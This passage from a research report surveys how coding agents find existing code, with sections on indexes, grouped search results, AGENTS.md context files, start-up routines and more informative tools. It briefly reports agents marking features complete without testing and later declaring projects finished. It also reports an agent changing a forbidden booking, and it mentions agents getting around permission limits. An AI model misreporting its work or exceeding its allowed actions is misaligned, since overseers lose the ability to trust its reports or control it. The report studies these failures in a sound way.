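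Finding the right file also didn't always lead to a fix. On the Python tasks, the index nearly doubled the share of runs that reached a correct file early, from 42.4% to 82.9%, but solved tasks rose only from 45.5% to 47.6%. Most of the overall gain came from Go, where solved tasks rose from 29.9% to 47.1%. Bhola and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for any single language, since each has only 20 to 37 tasks.

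An index also doesn't help if the agent doesn't query it. In April 2026, an engineer writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine real bugs in Kubernetes, a project with millions of lines of code. Some agents had only an index, some had only a local copy of the code, and some had both. In early trials, the agents with both skipped the index whenever the bug report named a file, so the engineer had to order them to query it first. On one bug, this query led an agent to code it needed to understand before choosing a fix.

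The other failures in that experiment had little to do with search. Fixing one bug required the existing field `RestartCount`, but every agent added a new field called `Attempt`. On another bug, two agents saw a partial fix in the code and stopped without making the second change it needed. Nine bugs are too few for reliable rates, but RepoReuse and FixedBench found the same mistakes on a larger scale.

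### The right file and the wrong function

Agents can also miss things inside a file they have found. In *RepoNav*, Chai, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when agents failed to identify the function a fix should change, 44% to 58% of the time they had reached the right file but picked the wrong function, depending on the model and its tools. Chai and colleagues think agents often settle on a prominent function near the search result before looking at its neighbors. In the same way, an agent could open `throttle.py` at `allow_request`, never scroll down to `seconds_left`, and write its own version of that function.

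RepoNav changes how the agent sees search results. An ordinary code search returns a flat list of snippets. RepoNav groups the snippets by file and ranks the files. If s₁ is the similarity of a file's best snippet to the query, and m is the average of its top three, then

score = 0.5 × s₁ + 0.5 × m

A file with similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 0.70, while a file with three similarities of 0.8 scores 0.80, so a file with several good matches can outrank one with a single higher match.

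For each of the top files, the agent sees up to two functions whose names match its query, a few others from the same file, and a short list of candidates to inspect. It can also call `list_symbols`, which lists a file's functions and classes without their code.

Chai and colleagues tested seven models on 560 Python tasks. The agent had to name the files and functions to change, and got credit only if its top five answers included all the correct ones:

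| What the agent had | Correct files | Correct functions |
|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 73.3% | 44.1% |
| With snippet search | 75.3% | 48.4% |
| With snippet search and `list_symbols` | 75.5% | 50.9% |
| With RepoNav | 77.4% | 55.7% |

The agent in the third row has the same listing tool as RepoNav, but RepoNav still found more functions, so the layout of the results seems to help as well as the extra tool. In another test, with a single model, the agent found 47.0% of functions when the search results included more of each file's structure, against 52.1% with RepoNav's short outline, and it used more tokens.

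With that model, RepoNav used 62,400 tokens per task, about twice as many as snippet search's 31,700, and took 25 seconds instead of 16. The agents in this study didn't write any patches. Better function-finding may not lead to equally better fixes, since the Python agents gained little from SuperCoder's index.

### Context files

A team can also write down what exists in a context file, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, and many repositories now have one. The harness loads the file at the start of each session, so the agent doesn't have to decide to look for it. These files typically contain a project overview, build and test commands, and the team's conventions.

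In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether context files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 bugs from popular Python projects and on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent worked without a context file, with a model-generated one and, in the lesser-known projects, with the developers' own.

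Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

The effect on cost was clearer, with generated files raising the cost per task by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others. The paper reports that the developers' files raised it by at most 19%, but the paper's table shows GPT-5.2's cost rising from 38 to 54 cents, or about 42%, so 19% looks like the average for the four agents.

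The extra money paid for more searches, file reads and tests when agents had a context file. But the agents didn't reach the files that needed changing any sooner, even though nearly all the context files generated by three of the four models included a project overview. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, took longer because it searched for the context file and reread it, although the text was already in its prompt.

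The overviews did little, which isn't surprising given their length. The developers' files averaged 641 words for repositories that averaged 3,337 files, or about one word for every five files. That leaves room to describe little more than the main folders, which an agent can list with one command.

Specific instructions worked much better. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a possible example of a useful warning. The context file for a project called opshin mentions that the project's full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per run without the file, 2.4 times with it, and 1.7 times when it had the same information in a file to read on demand. These averages come from only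 five tasks, and the difference could be due to chance.

Khatri's main experiment also found no effect on success. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. With 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the study was too small to be strong evidence by itself. Khatri estimated by simulation that it would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

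Khatri's reading of the near misses is more useful. In one task, an agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. No description of the repository would have corrected that. When agents fail for lack of skill, their failures can't be used to test whether a context file supplies missing knowledge.

Both studies also judged the work by running tests, which can't detect duplicates. A context file that pointed to `throttle.py` could increase reuse, as the list of functions did in RepoReuse, without changing either study's results. The evidence is fairly good that context files don't help agents pass more tests, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether they prevent duplication.

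### How written inventories go out of date

Nothing forces a context file to change when the code does. Suppose the weather service's file lists `throttle.py` as the location of the rate limiting code, but the team later moves rate limiting to separate equipment in front of the service. An agent that trusts the file may edit code that no longer runs. It may also read less of the project, as agents with a list of functions did in RepoReuse, and so miss the signs that the file is wrong.

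The evaluations above probably understate this problem. Gloaguen and colleagues generated their context files from the same version of the code the agents worked on, so those files had no time to go out of date.

Even simple facts in documentation can become outdated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an automated reviewer whose header misstated its number of rules, and a library of instructions whose README gave three inconsistent counts. The CNCF engineer similarly says that written guides for agents become one more system to maintain in a large, changing project.

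A partial remedy is to let software check the inventory. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a project map that stores a hash of the project's source, a short code calculated from the contents. If the source changes, the hash no longer matches, and the harness can warn the agent or rebuild the map. SuperCoder's index goes further by updating the entries for changed files. Neither method works for the reasons behind a design, which only a person can keep current.

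### Start-up routines for long tasks

An agent that works on a project for days has to survey its own earlier work at the start of every session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares such an agent to a team of engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. It recommends using an initializer agent to set up the environment in the first session, then a coding agent that makes a little progress in each later session and leaves clear records for the next one.

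According to AI Engineer (2026), a page from a conference talk, the initializer creates a list of features, a progress file, a Git repository and a script that prepares the environment. The feature list records whether each feature passes its tests. At the start of a session, the agent can read the progress file and the feature list instead of working everything out again from the code.

The accuracy of these records depends on the session that wrote them. A summary of the guidance, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, says Anthropic observed that agents often marked a feature as complete without testing it from end to end. Later agents saw that a lot of work existed and wrongly declared the whole project finished. Rerunning the tests at the start of a session would catch some of these errors. A progress file also leaves out changes a colleague made after it was written,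 so the agent should check the Git history as well.

Anthropic has since written that harness design has a "substantial impact" on long coding tasks, and that other developers have arrived at similar methods. These claims are based on the experience of one company and its customers, not on a comparison of the same agent with and without the routine.

### Making the environment easier to see

Instead of telling the agent to look harder, a developer can change what its tools report. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, studied 142 failed runs from five benchmarks, in which agents handled airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records. For each run, they found the first step that went wrong and sorted it into one of six categories. For five of them, they changed the tools:

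| Failure | Example | Change to the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Not finding needed information | The agent reads the first page of a patient's records and takes it for all of them | The reply includes how many records exist and how many the agent has |
| Losing track of its position | The agent works in the wrong folder | Changing folders returns the new location and its contents |
| Mishandling a tool's output | The agent miscalculates an average | The tool returns the calculated or sorted result |
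| Breaking a rule of the business | The agent changes a booking that the airline doesn't allow it to change | The tool refuses, and labels which bookings the agent can change |
| Not following the user's instructions | The agent creates a file with the wrong content | None |
| Running out of turns or tokens | The agent fetches a profile and its orders separately | One reply contains both |

The first two categories are failures to survey and made up 27% to 30% of the failures, depending on the model. The change to the folder command would also have helped the Terminal-Bench agent that built a website in the wrong place.

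With all the changes, success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Song and colleagues designed the changes by studying 30 tasks from each benchmark, and success on those tasks rose by 11.8 points on average. A fairer estimate is the 7.0-point rise on 20 other tasks from each benchmark.

Some changes helped GPT-4.1 with surveying. On the tasks that Song and colleagues had studied, its failures in the first two categories fell from 16 to 3. Ten of the original 16 came from the medical records, where the agent had not realized that it was seeing only part of a patient's history, but none of the remaining three did. However, four medical runs ran out of tokens because the agent had more to read.

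Overall, the changes cut the cost of running the agents by 7% to 18%, because the agents needed fewer turns. But costs rose 29% to 33% on the medical tasks, partly because the earlier agents had stopped before they had all the records.

The models in this study (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3) are old, and newer ones may keep better track of where they are. The method also depends on knowing in advance what an agent is likely to miss. A tool can easily report that a folder has changed or that a list is incomplete, but a file-writing tool that warns the agent when its new function does the same job as an existing one is harder to build.

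### Ranking the evidence

The measures differ a lot in how well anyone has tested them. In rough order, from the best evidence to the weakest:

| Measure | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Context files | Two controlled studies, the larger with 438 tasks and four agents, found no clear gain in success, and the larger found higher costs | Neither measured duplication |
| Better-organized search results | A controlled comparison with seven models and 560 tasks found more of the right functions | The agents wrote no code |
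| Code index | A controlled comparison with 91 tasks found more bugs fixed | One model, tested by the product's maker, with no clear gain over another agent's text search |
| More informative tools | Success rose on 100 tasks that the designers had not studied | Older models, and several changes at once |
| Start-up routines | Anthropic's account of its own work | No comparison with and without them |
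| Read-before-edit rules, planning modes, approval and restricted credentials | Vendors' documentation and reports of incidents | No measured effect on how often agents do damage |

The prompts that tell an agent it can leave working code alone belong near the top of this list because they had large effects in a controlled test, though on only two models.

The measures in the last row need a different kind of evidence. No experiment is needed to show that an account without permission to delete can't delete anything. Experiments could measure how often agents get around such limits and how much ordinary work the limits prevent. For planning modes and approval, even the basic benefit is uncertain, because it depends on whether the person reading the plan notices what the agent missed.
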